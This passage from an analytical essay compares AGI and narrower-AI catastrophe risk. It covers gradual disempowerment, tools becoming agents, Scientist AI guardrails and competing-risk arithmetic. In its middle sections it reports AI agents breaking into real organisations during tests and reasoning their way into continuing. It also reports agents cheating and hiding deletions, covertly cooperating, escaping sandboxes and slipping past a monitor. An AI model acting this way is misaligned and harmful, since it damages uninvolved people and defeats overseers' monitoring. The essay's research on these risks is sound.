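Turchin thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a wider catastrophe. In a world war, nuclear weapons could destroy cities and bunkers, biological weapons could spread to remote places, and drones could attack people whom both had missed. Together, these weapons would come closer to causing extinction than any of them alone, because each could reach some of the people who would survive the others. Large stocks of autonomous weapons would also make an AI takeover easier, because an AI that couldn't build its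 own army might seize an existing one.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, discuss drone swarms and the use of AI around nuclear weapons. For swarms, they consider barriers and disincentives as well as the danger. One obvious disincentive is that governments usually want to defeat or rule people, and a weapon that attacks everyone serves neither purpose.

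### Harms that build up

A catastrophe could also develop slowly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which a series of smaller harms weakens society until it collapses permanently after a trigger that a stronger society might have survived. She distinguishes this from a "decisive" risk, in which a single abrupt event would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

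In Kasirzadeh's mechanism, something goes wrong in one place, the effects spread to connected systems, feedback makes them worse, and eventually the whole system passes a tipping point. For example, a government might respond to unrest with AI surveillance, which might provoke more unrest and lead the government to add more surveillance.

In a simple model, gradual weakening can have a sudden effect. Suppose each failure in a network causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − *R*) failures. The total is 2 if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* reaches 1, that limit disappears and one failure can spread through the entire network. Lower reserves, less trust and closer connections could each raise *R* slightly without causing a disaster by themselves.

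Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Forged media have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers can enter homes through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Rival American and Chinese blocs have divided the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

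Most of this scenario requires no AGI. Many separate systems do the damage, and Kasirzadeh says the argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme abilities. But the mass unemployment assumes something close to AGI. New jobs fail to appear because AI handles its own maintenance and even creative development. Without that assumption, the forged media, cyberattacks and wars could still happen, but people would keep more of their income and influence.

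The scenario is more convincing about how a collapse could spread than about why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed. Those connections can turn a local disaster into a global one, but they also let countries send each other vaccines, food and spare parts, and most economies were growing again within a year or so of the first lockdowns. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would be existential only if something permanently prevented recovery, such as a pathogen that persisted or a regime that nobody could remove.

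### AI as a risk factor

AI could also contribute to extinction by making some other disaster more likely or harder to handle. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) calls this kind of contributor a "risk factor", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord. A standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity directly but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

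Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways that AI in use or under development in 2022 could contribute to extinction or permanent collapse. Competition over AI could increase tension between nuclear powers and divert money and attention from other dangers. Algorithms that choose what people see on social media could spread false claims about vaccines or climate change, weakening the response to a pandemic or to global warming. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found no significant effect on natural dangers such as asteroids, except that AI could make governments less able to respond to crises in general.

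None of these paths requires AGI, and each seems possible. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate the size of any effect, and they mostly set aside the ways AI could reduce the same risks. AI could make a pandemic more dangerous by spreading false claims about vaccines, or less dangerous by helping to design vaccines, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

A risk factor can also matter much more for catastrophe than for extinction or permanent collapse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear war between great powers has a 10% chance of happening this century and that 1% of such wars would end in permanent collapse. If rivalry over AI raises the chance of war to 12%, it adds two percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe but only 0.02 points to the risk of permanent collapse.

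One way narrower AI could lead to extinction or permanent collapse is by increasing the risks specific to AGI. If companies or governments get used to cutting corners on safety as they compete over today's AI, they may do the same when they build AGI.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an existential catastrophe that requires neither a sudden disaster nor an AI that seeks power. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

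If AI did all these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions could thrive without looking after people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If most wages disappeared, businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might come to resemble an oil state that can ignore its citizens. Culture could also become more dangerous. An ideology that destroyed its followers would once have died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

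Competition makes this hard to resist, since companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to rivals that don't. Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken another. If a government taxed AI and gave everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but lose influence. If the economy grew tenfold while the share under human control fell to 20%, people would be twice as rich but have only a minority say in how the world used its resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live. Only absolute disempowerment threatens extinction. Relative disempowerment would count as existential if it permanently prevented humanity from choosing its own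 future, although some people might prefer it to the present.

Narrower AI is enough for the early steps, since it can replace some workers, help governments watch their citizens and shape what people read. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. As long as any large group of essential tasks still requires people, those people keep some bargaining power. Institutions would no longer need people only if they had robots as well as either AGI or Drexler's bounded services, the same requirement as for a dictatorship that needs no helpers.

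Chin lists the level of AI competence required for gradual loss of control as "variable", which fits the start of the process better than the end. "Incremental" in the subtitle of Kulveit and colleagues' paper describes the pace of AI development and doesn't imply that the final systems would have limited abilities. Full disempowerment is therefore mostly an AGI risk, though it can begin with narrower AI. Alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent it, because people as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

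### Would people notice in time?

People have time to respond to slow harms. Organisations adopt AI one task at a time, over years, so if a system does damage, customers can leave, victims can sue and legislators can restrict that use before it spreads.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both overlook this kind of resistance. In their scenarios, feedback only makes harms worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI, and thinks these conflicts could redirect or reverse its spread. The biggest disruption might come before advanced AI, because people act on what they expect, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

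Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to become powerless without conflict, but conflict doesn't guarantee a better result. A backlash could produce sensible laws, or it could produce unrest that gives governments a reason to automate their police.

The harm may also be hard to see until it is too late. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative AI risk to the build-up to a financial crisis. Banks gradually held less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Wages might be similarly misleading. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages would give workers little reason to object during those early stages, when they would have the most power to do so.

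Even people who are worried about the total risk may approve each step towards it. Vredenburgh points out that one more use of AI usually brings clear benefits and adds very little danger, so a rule that forbids seriously risky choices may never apply to any single use. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 decisions each carry an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, no decision looks reckless, but the total risk is about 9.5%.

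Finally, dependence on AI can take away people's means of correcting society's course. A strike is powerless if AI can do the strikers' work, and a protest is less effective if automated police can predict and prevent it. Voters can still demand change, but officials may rely on AI to draft the new law, explain what it means and enforce it.

The comparison with oil states partly supports this argument. Oil money has helped many governments ignore their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive a new source of revenue. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, courts and army, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a state hardly needed its people.

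Because the danger depends on timing, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence while people can still act on the results, for example by tracking labour's share of income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Vredenburgh suggests testing the resilience of whole systems, as central banks do with stress tests. A government could do this by requiring a hospital network or tax office to work without AI for a week. An institution that failed would already be unable to switch its AI off, even if that AI were far from AGI.

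## Do AI tools turn into agents?

A hospital that uses AI only as a tool can switch it off and carry on more slowly because its staff still make the decisions, but it may not be able to once it has handed those decisions to agents. If tools tend to become agents, narrower AI is partly an early stage of AGI, and a government can't simply accept more of one risk in exchange for less of the other. The debate over whether tools become agents began in 2012, and there is now enough experience to check most of the predictions.

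### Karnofsky's two steps

Karnofsky's argument, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, assumes that programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, and so can have the program display its result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky thought, without great confidence, that intelligence naturally divides in this way. He saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its users, because it would have no instructions to bring about any outcome.

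Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people had argued that a tool would need to act to gather data, and he replied that it could recommend what to collect and leave the decision to people. Others worried that self-improvement would produce an agent. He replied that programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. He had also been told that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so security measures would be needed to stop them. That is a large concession, because tool AI then protects people only if something prevents others from building agents.

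A tool can also lead people towards agents by answering honestly. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical owner who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI run things. The tool could recommend this without any desire for power, just by judging correctly what would work.

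### Why people remove the human

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied to Karnofsky in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In the economic half of the reply, Gwern argues that companies gain more by removing people from a process as AI improves. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process accounts for more of the total time as other parts get faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour for a manager to review the result. Skipping the review saves 10% of the time. If AI then does the other nine hours of work in nine minutes, the job takes 69 minutes, and skipping the review makes it almost eight times as fast.

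The person using the tool may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

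Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because learning involves choices. An agent can decide which examples to study, how long to think, what to look up and which experiment to run next. For the same reason, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. An agent can also always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

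The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also concerns ability rather than safety, so a company might still accept a slower system to avoid a disaster. Gwern allows that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, is less clear than it looks. It doesn't steer the car, but so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic it predicts.

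### Many services or one agent

Drexler expected AI to become capable of nearly all human tasks, but didn't think this required a general agent. A good translator, to use one of his examples, needs broad knowledge of the world but has a bounded task, which ends once the text is translated. Drexler thought specialised services could divide up AI research in the same way, so that AI could improve AI very quickly without any system rewriting itself. People could guide and monitor this research from outside the fastest part of the process, instead of approving every step.

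Drexler had a similar answer to the worry that AI advisers would manipulate their clients. If developers reward an adviser for what its clients achieve, it can score higher by manipulating their decisions. He proposed optimising the advice for results given the action a client takes, so that the adviser isn't rewarded for influencing the choice. He conceded that competition might still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages".

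In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many jobs don't divide neatly. Ngo's example was the essay itself. To write it, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's theory in mind and revise that impression as he went, and it isn't obvious how one service could understand the theory and another write about it. Many jobs also draw on the same skills, so one system with those skills would be more efficient than dozens that each learned them separately.

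A collection of services might also start to behave like an agent. Some part of it would have to decide which services to use for an unfamiliar task, and that part would need broad knowledge and long-range plans. Ngo also pointed out that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy. The company might then give the whole collection an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he wrote that he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important.

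### What developers built

Karnofsky's default held for about ten years. The first widely used chatbots answered questions and left any action to people. Developers then connected the same kind of model to files, web browsers and command lines, and trained it on long tasks with reinforcement learning. Karnofsky was right that calculation could be separated from action, but that separation also made it easy to add the action later.

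METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, that length was about 50 minutes in early 2025. At that rate, it would have reached nearly seven hours by November 2026. Some AI runs have lasted much longer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of November 2026, describes a 30-hour run that put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. The translation of a 500,000-line codebase, mentioned earlier, took less than two weeks. These are showpieces, and an hour of running time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, but nobody could have approved each step.

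People pay for AI tools that act as agents. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within six months of its general release. Claude Code now has an "auto mode", in which a classifier checks for dangerous actions so that the user doesn't have to. Amdahl's law would lead one to expect this, since human checks limit how much a faster agent can speed up the work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If they are right, computing will not stay expensive enough to preserve human jobs or human oversight for long.

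Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up very well, but the argument about learning has a more mixed record. Language models gained most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had selected, without taking any actions. Reinforcement learning then improved their ability to use that knowledge in long tasks. Gwern later noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents well even though it had only learned to predict text. A model that predicts what people write must also predict their plans, so these tools were never quite as passive as Google Maps.

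Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book. They argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers want that. This seems plausible for systems that learn to complete long and varied tasks, but much less so for specialised models.

Drexler was partly right about structure. Agents now hand parts of a large project to subagents, and Genewein and colleagues list large groups of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. But the subagents are usually general models too, often the same one with different instructions, as one would expect from Ngo's argument about shared skills. General models also arrived before specialised services had replaced people in most skilled jobs, though Drexler and Ngo had both expected the reverse.

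It is therefore more accurate to say that people build tools into agents than that tools become agents. Specialised models, including the biological design tools that agents can now operate, still do one thing on request. They don't lead to AGI by themselves, though general agents probably do. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier model, on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. By most definitions it is still narrower than AGI, though a successor might not be. A company that improves such a model makes today's agents more capable of both good and harm, and also brings AGI closer.

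### Four break-ins

Current agents' behaviour provides some evidence about misalignment in AI short of AGI. In July 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It published a longer assessment in September.

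All four incidents happened during exercises built by the same outside company. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Each was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The incidents involved seven runs, since four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company count as one incident. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

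| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
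| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier transcript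 were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 was easier to correct, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

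The configuration mistake can't explain everything that happened in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August, describes a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that OpenAI's agents also took unauthorised actions in that test. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its own four incidents, but *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents communicated and collaborated before their July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

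These incidents involved misalignment, because the systems did serious harm that neither their developers nor their users intended. They also fit the experiments on reward-seeking, in which training can favour a high score over what people want. But the four Claude models were still trying to complete the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. An agent that breaks into a company to finish a test is dangerous in roughly the same way as a reckless employee. A takeover would require aims beyond the task, or a task so large that pursuing it recklessly would have the same result.

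It would also require the ability to resist correction, which current agents mostly lack. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and five in which the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need to start running without permission, but the agents involved all seem far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

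But monitoring isn't foolproof. When Anthropic tested its defences on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a different kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### How often agents misbehave

Newer models have done better in tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the next version, Mythos 5.2, showed less tendency in controlled tests to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program.

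Anthropic is cautious about how far its simulated results apply to the real world. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better or worse on real systems than these rates suggest. A fall from about 80% to about 30% is still too large to dismiss. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which suggests developers can change this kind of behaviour.

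Cheating is a milder and more common form of misconduct. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to get around the rules in the cybersecurity tests, with GPT-5.4 doing so about 14.1% of the time.

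The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file another team was using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

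Rates also differed widely within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although Google released them less than a week apart. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. High rates matter more in open-weight models because developers can't recall those models after release.

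Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable agents inevitably behave badly. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable than most of the models that cheated more. But most of these scenarios involved ordinary tasks, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) raises the concern that such a model would do worse damage where more is at stake. A model could also behave well on ordinary tasks and badly in a rare situation that nobody thought to test. Anthropic had never tested its models in an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality before they attacked real companies.

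The expected number of harmful actions depends on the number of tasks as well as the rate per task. If people gave agents about 2.7 times as many opportunities of the same kind, that would cancel out the fall from 80% to 30%. In ordinary use, the rates are much lower. An Anthropic report on Mythos 5.1 put certain kinds of misconduct, including work with safety checks disabled, at fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Even so, 10 million responses at a rate of 0.01% would include 1,000 such cases. Most would be trivial, but agents with access to power grids or laboratories would need a much lower rate than agents that edit spreadsheets.

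Misalignment is already a risk of narrower AI, though takeover isn't. Better training and monitoring of today's agents can reduce both current accidents and the chance that the first AGI inherits the same faults. But companies will probably give more reliable agents more access and check them less, which could offset some of the safety gain.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Some researchers still hope to build highly capable systems that aren't agents. The best-known proposal is "Scientist AI", led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out the instruction to act, but that isn't enough for a neural network, because programmers don't write its internal steps and training could give it hidden aims that influence its answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues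 (2026) try to remove the incentive to develop such aims.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and in the process may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would first convert its training text into statements about who said what. If a company's press release claims that a drug is safe, the data would record that the company made this claim on a certain date. Only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would be recorded as facts. The system, called the Predictor, would treat the drug's safety as unknown and use all the evidence to estimate the probability that it is safe. Someone who asked about the drug should then get that estimate, not an imitation of what a person would say.

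The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining initial assumptions with the data. Given initial assumptions *P*₀ and data *D*, the ideal answer to a question *y* in context *x* is *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*). The Predictor can answer directly, or it can generate several possible explanations, estimate how likely each is, and average over them.

The central rule is that training must never depend on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. For example, if people believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A training process that rewarded forecasts for coming true would reward this one, and could gradually select a system that makes the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues would train only on a fixed set of data, so training would not reward the Predictor for causing the failure. The Predictor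 could still predict the effect of publishing the forecast. Later observations could be added to the data for a future version, but only as further facts to explain.

Separate software decides what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of specified harms. If the odds of harm are 1 to 10,000 without the answer and 1 to 1,000 with it, the log odds rise by ln 10, or about 2.3. The system withholds the answer if this increase exceeds a chosen threshold.

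### What the safety argument assumes

A dishonest Predictor could defeat this check by underestimating the harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind the check:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. With invented figures, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

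The proof matters less than the reasons to think that *R* and *C* are small. *R* should be small because the harms would require many coordinated errors. If a disaster needed 20 particular underestimates, each with an independent one in ten chance, only one Predictor in 10²⁰ would make them all. *C* should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, and so does not directly favour dangerous Predictors.

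But the errors might not be independent. A Predictor with a single hidden aim could make all 20 for the same reason, and if one in 1,000 Predictors had such an aim, *R* would be about 0.001. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden aim would still have to produce a precise pattern of wrong answers, which would be rare before training and would generally reduce accuracy. The aim might also show up in the written explanations. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. Modern training can also readily produce patterns that would almost never arise by chance, so the risk depends heavily on whether the ban on rewarding consequences works as well as they hope.

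The proof also measures safety against the ideal posterior rather than the truth, so an honest Predictor will miss any hazard that the data don't reveal. It requires that nobody has deliberately manipulated the initial assumptions or the data. The paper states what the conversion of text must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, agents that people build on top of a Predictor, or deliberate misuse.

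The exclusion of misuse matters most for the comparison with narrower AI. A perfectly honest Predictor might give excellent advice about pathogens. Developers could set the guardrail to refuse such questions, but the proof wouldn't apply if someone removed the guardrail. Scientist AI is therefore mainly an attempt to reduce misalignment risk, and it could leave the risk from malicious users unchanged or increase it.

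### Could Scientist AI compete?

Gwern's objections apply fully to Scientist AI. Customers who want finished work will not be satisfied with a probability, and a system that learns only from fixed data can't practise a task until it succeeds, the way today's agents do in training. Averaging over many explanations would also take more computation per answer. The Scientist AI paper presents a theory but no trained system to compare with current models, so there is no evidence yet of how large the disadvantage would be.

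Bengio and colleagues don't expect everyone to give up agents. The Predictor could be valuable for forecasting and science, where people mainly want to know what is true, and it could check the actions of agents that other companies build. Checking agents would be a more realistic way to compete, because a company could keep its agent and add the Predictor as a guardrail. This might also help with the weakness that Anthropic found in its monitor. A system that recorded "the agent claims that this is a simulation", and then estimated whether the claim was true, should be harder to persuade than one that accepted the agent's reasoning without checking it.

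The guardrail would have to predict the effects of the agent's actions, which might require it to be nearly as capable as the agent. It would also have to be fast. In the example of the job that AI finishes in nine minutes, an hour-long human review is the obvious step to cut. A company might keep an automatic check that took nine seconds, because it would add less than 2% to the time.

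## How can total risk be divided between kinds of AI?

A guardrail like Scientist AI might make AI takeover less likely but leave engineered pandemics as likely as before. How much this would reduce total risk depends on the size of each risk and how the two combine. Invented figures can show how this works, and real forecasts can replace them later.

### Two independent risks

Let *G* be the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe over some period if nothing else causes one first, and let *N* be the same chance for narrower AI. Both have to refer to the same period and the same kind of disaster, so an estimate of *G* for extinction shouldn't be combined with an estimate of *N* for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

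If the two risks are independent, so that neither affects the chance of the other, people escape both with probability (1 − *G*)(1 − *N*). Therefore:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *G*)(1 − *N*).

With *G* at 10% and *N* at 3%, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 = 12.7%. If better alignment halves *G*, the total falls by 4.85 percentage points, to 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 7.85%. It doesn't fall by the full 5 points because in 3% of the cases where alignment prevents an AGI catastrophe, narrower AI causes one anyway.

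The formula can also be rearranged to calculate one risk from the total and the other risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same algebra on forecasts of total extinction risk and of extinction risk from biology to infer the risk from everything else. In the example, a total of 12.7% and a *G* of 10% give *N* = 1 − 0.873/0.9 = 3%, whereas subtracting *G* from the total would give 2.7%.

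Lowering *G* by one percentage point lowers total risk by 1 − *N* points, and lowering *N* by one point lowers it by 1 − *G* points. In the example, these reductions are 0.97 and 0.90 points, so they are nearly equal. If *G* were 90% and *N* were 30%, they would be 0.70 and 0.10 points. Lowering AGI risk would then reduce the total seven times as much, because preventing a disaster from narrower AI does little good if AGI will probably cause one anyway.

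People find it hard to judge how separate risks contribute to a total. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked about 2,000 participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the most likely disasters. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers the total risk under each complete plan rather than each project's separate benefit. In a later online discussion, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

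### Which catastrophe comes first

Humanity can go extinct only once, so extinction from one cause rules out extinction from any other. Statisticians call such causes competing risks and study them mostly in medicine, where a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer.

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazard rates for independent causes simply add up. If AGI has a constant hazard rate of *g* per period and narrower AI has one of *n*, then *G* = 1 − e^(−*g*) and *N* = 1 − e^(−*n*). Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the formula for the chance that a particular cause strikes first. For narrower AI, it is

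*n*/(*g* + *n*) × [1 − e^(−(*g* + *n*))],

which is narrower AI's share of the combined hazard, multiplied by the total risk.

A 10% risk from AGI corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.105, and a 3% risk from narrower AI to about 0.030. Narrower AI's share of the combined rate is 0.030/0.136, or 22%, so the chance that it is the cause is 22% of the 12.7% total risk, or about 2.85%. After alignment halves *G*, the AGI hazard rate is about 0.051. Narrower AI's share rises to 37%, but the total risk falls to 7.85%, so the chance that narrower AI is the cause is about 2.92%. The table also includes the case with much higher risks, in which people remove AGI risk entirely.

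| | *G* = 10%, *N* = 3% | *G* halved to 5% | *G* = 90%, *N* = 30% | *G* cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 12.7% | 7.85% | 93% | 30% |
| Chance that AGI is the cause | 9.85% | 4.93% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Chance that narrower AI is the cause | 2.85% | 2.92% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Narrower AI's share of the total | 22% | 37% | 13% | 100% |

In both cases some risk moves from AGI to narrower AI because AGI pre-empts narrower AI less often, not because narrower AI has become more dangerous. The amount that moves is less than a tenth of a percentage point when the risks are low and 17.5 points when they are high. In the high-risk case, more than a fifth of the catastrophes that AGI would have caused happen anyway, but the total risk still falls by 63 points.

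This kind of redistribution can never cancel the whole gain. However far AGI risk falls, the chance that narrower AI is the cause can't rise above *N* unless narrower AI becomes more dangerous.

Constant hazard rates are a simplification, since narrower AI exists now and AGI, by most definitions, doesn't. If all the danger from narrower AI came before any danger from AGI, narrower AI would be the cause with probability *N*, and reducing AGI risk wouldn't change that. If it all came afterwards, the probability that narrower AI was the cause would be (1 − *G*)*N*. In the low-risk case these probabilities are 3% and 2.7%, so the order hardly matters, but in the high-risk case they are 30% and 3%.

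### Share and probability

It is easy to mistake a larger share of total risk for a larger danger. In the United States, the death rate from cancer fell by 25% between 1991 and 2014. Yet Harding, Sloan and colleagues (2018), in *Transitions From Heart Disease to Cancer as the Leading Cause of Death*, report that cancer killed more people than heart disease in 22 states in 2014, up from one state in 1993. This happened because the death rate from heart disease had fallen even more, by 47%. Readers correctly told that cancer was overtaking heart disease could easily have concluded that cancer was getting worse.

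The probability of death from one cause can also rise when that cause becomes less dangerous. Koller and colleagues imagine a trial in which patients who receive a placebo have a hazard rate of 1 for death from lung cancer and 0.5 for death from anything else. By their formula, other causes eventually kill a third of these patients. One treatment halves the lung cancer hazard and leaves the other hazard unchanged, so other causes eventually kill half. Another treatment cuts the lung cancer hazard by 40% and the other hazard by 20%, yet other causes eventually kill 40% of the patients who take it, up from a third with the placebo.

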